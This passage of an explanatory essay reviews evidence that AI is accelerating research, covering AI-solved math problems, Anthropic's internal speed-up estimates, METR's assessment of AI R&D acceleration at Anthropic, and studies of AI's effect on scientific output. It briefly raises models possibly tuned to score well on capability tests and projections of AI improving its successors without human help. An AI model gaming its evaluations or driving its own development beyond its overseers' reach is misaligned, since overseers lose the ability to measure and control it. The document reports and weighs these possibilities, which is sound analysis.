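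Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle, because researchers reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method improved the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried, at very little cost. People may have spent much less on these records than on security, or AI companies may be making such discoveries and keeping them secret. Google and OpenAI have announced that their own models made their systems more efficient, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with developing leading language models.

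If secrecy is the explanation, it weakens the argument's first premise, because other researchers cannot build on a hidden idea until they find it themselves.

### Problems that mathematicians had left open

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, most of which they drew up long before AI could help solve them. By mid-August 2026, AI had contributed to solving two problems and half of a third from the five lists that Cunningham and Rush examined. The best known is the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain equations can be reversed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to it.

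Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, they and AI systems solved two more and half of another. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, two or more would come in a period that long about one time in three, so Green's list alone is weak evidence that mathematics has sped up.

Paul Erdős left many more problems, which makes changes in the pace of solutions easier to see. Solutions became more frequent in 2024, for reasons that Cunningham and Rush cannot explain, and more frequent again in 2026, when AI accounted for many of them. But Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the paper that a website cites for it, and the website's owner, Thomas Bloom, warns against doing so.

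In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI cautioned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is valid, mathematicians still have to understand the result and check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

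That work could soon determine how fast research moves. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would settle at least a million open questions by the end of the year and that people would understand few of the answers. OpenAI's release is far smaller, but a mathematician who needs a day to understand each manuscript would already need about three working years to understand them all.

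These results are strong evidence that artificial minds can make discoveries. We can learn less from them about elasticity, because companies rarely publish how many problems their models tried and failed to solve, or what the attempts cost.

### How much faster Anthropic improves its models

AI companies have used more AI in their own research than almost anyone else. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model,

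output per researcher = (amount of code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 = 2.8 times the old level

The result hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for the rest of the work. Researchers would then use faster coding mainly to free up time for their other tasks. They would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their total output would be 2.75 times the old level.

More lines of code may not mean more useful code. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa describes colleagues who now build elaborate tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Correcting only for longer code lowers his estimate to about 2, and his best guess is 2.5.

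Research at an AI company also needs computing power, so the pace of progress rises by less than researchers' output. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the elasticity of progress with respect to that output at roughly 0.55. Researchers who get 2.5 times as much done would then speed up progress about 1.7 times, so an eightfold rise in code would less than double the pace of progress.

Anthropic was cautious in its own statements, describing the effect of AI in April 2026 as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report that August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two for the speedup.

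Over the same months, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to ratings Anthropic made with its own models. This is consistent with a speed-up of less than two. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

### METR's investigation

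From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic, where they saw results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

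The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's central figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace.

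METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

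Outsiders cannot fully check any of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too.

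Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than METR's estimate of progress suggests. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these answers little weight and had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). In METR's experiment of early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Even if the poll answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals accompanied only a twofold gain for the company.

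### Other explanations for the doubling

Hanson lists several explanations for METR's result other than AI research taking off. The jump may happen only once, the tests may have become so easy that they no longer measure progress properly, or the company may have tuned its models to do well on them. The company may also have moved computing power from other training to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. METR's finding about computing power does not rule out this last explanation, because a company can change how it uses its chips without getting more of them.

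The choice of models also affects the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an online news report, says that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the published scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

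A new kind of model can also raise the pace without AI having done much of the research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have been the cause. They brought a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

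The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the speed-up to continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that on a naive extrapolation, AI would be building its successors without human help, known as full recursive self-improvement, in less than a year. METR saw no sign of a limit that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the limits several times during the investigation.

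One year of doubled progress is too short a record to tell a one-time speed-up from self-sustaining acceleration. On the most common estimate of efficiency growth, the acceleration would sustain itself only if each further point on the index made research about 15 percent more productive. METR's result does support the weaker claim that AI can speed up research at a company with plenty of chips and tasks that software can score.

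AI does less well when the research question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and Anthropic's newer models may do better, but the results suggest that carrying out an experiment has become easier more quickly than judging what the experiment should be.

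### More papers on fewer topics

Studies of other sciences mostly count papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI probably accounts for only part of the threefold difference.

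As a whole, though, research that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5 percent narrower than other research. Papers that built on the same AI study were also less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists toward questions that already have plenty of data. Most of the AI in their study was older machine learning rather than chatbots, so the narrowing did not come from many people asking the same model for ideas. The narrowing could still reduce the duplication exponent λ by crowding scientists onto the same topics.

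In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. After authors began using language models, their output rose by about a third on arXiv, a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on servers for biology and social science. The gains were largest for authors who were probably not native English speakers, which suggests much of the help was with writing.

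Good work also became harder to recognize. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to be published. Editors and readers therefore lost a quick way to sort papers at a time when they had more of them to read. The study also found that people who searched with an AI chatbot reached newer and less cited work, so AI may broaden scientists' reading even while it narrows the range of topics they study.

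Brand analyzed papers on arXiv up to 2025 and found less change. The number of papers about AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields grew only slightly faster than before. Authors who had posted papers before 2020 put their names on more papers, but their output barely rose once he divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Papers did not contain more theorems either. He also had an AI model review 4,800 proofs and found that errors were, if anything, more common in 2025. The errors included simple algebra mistakes that a chatbot could have caught, so many authors apparently were not using one to check their work.

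His data end just before the largest changes in mathematics. Mathematicians posted 377 papers on combinatorics in January 2026, close to the monthly average for 2025, and 743 in July. Nobody yet knows how many of the additional papers contain something new.

Laboratory results are a better check on AI's contribution to research than counts of papers. In 2025, Google gave its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses, a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found the answer through years of experiments but had not published it. The system proposed the same answer within two days. A paper the group published in 2023 already contained part of the answer, which makes the result less surprising. The biologists could recognize the right hypothesis only because they had already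 done the experiments, so such systems may speed up biology only modestly.

### Why the world still looks much the same

On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith predicts that the next few decades will be a golden age of science. He argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, greatly shortens the time it takes to explain a new experimental result, and can read the whole scientific literature.

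One of Smith's examples comes from OpenAI, which used thousands of agents to study a map of how disabling individual genes affects cells in the mouse brain. Each agent took one gene, compared the effects with earlier research and suggested an explanation. OpenAI estimated that people working through the genes one at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents reproduced what human analysts had found and suggested new leads, which laboratories now have to test. But the time estimate comes from the company that sells the model, and Smith calls the successes so far minor and preliminary.

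In another post on Noahpinion, Smith asks why so little has changed if machines are now cleverer than people. Productivity has grown at a decent but unremarkable rate, and most people live as they did before. He quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions, and François Chollet, who now suspects that intelligence has a ceiling. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance determines too much of the outcome.

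The evidence from mathematics does not contradict them, because finding a counterexample to an old conjecture requires no new measurements. Smith adds that a limit on how clever one mind can be would not restrict how many minds a data center can run. The argument about numbers could therefore hold even if Chollet is right.

Delay also explains some of the lack of change. Testing and review usually take nine years, so a drug that AI designed in 2026 would reach patients around 2035. Today's hospitals and productivity figures therefore cannot yet show whether AI has sped up medicine. Software and algorithms don't have this wait, so the modest rise in software releases and the flat public records for algorithms are harder to explain by delay.
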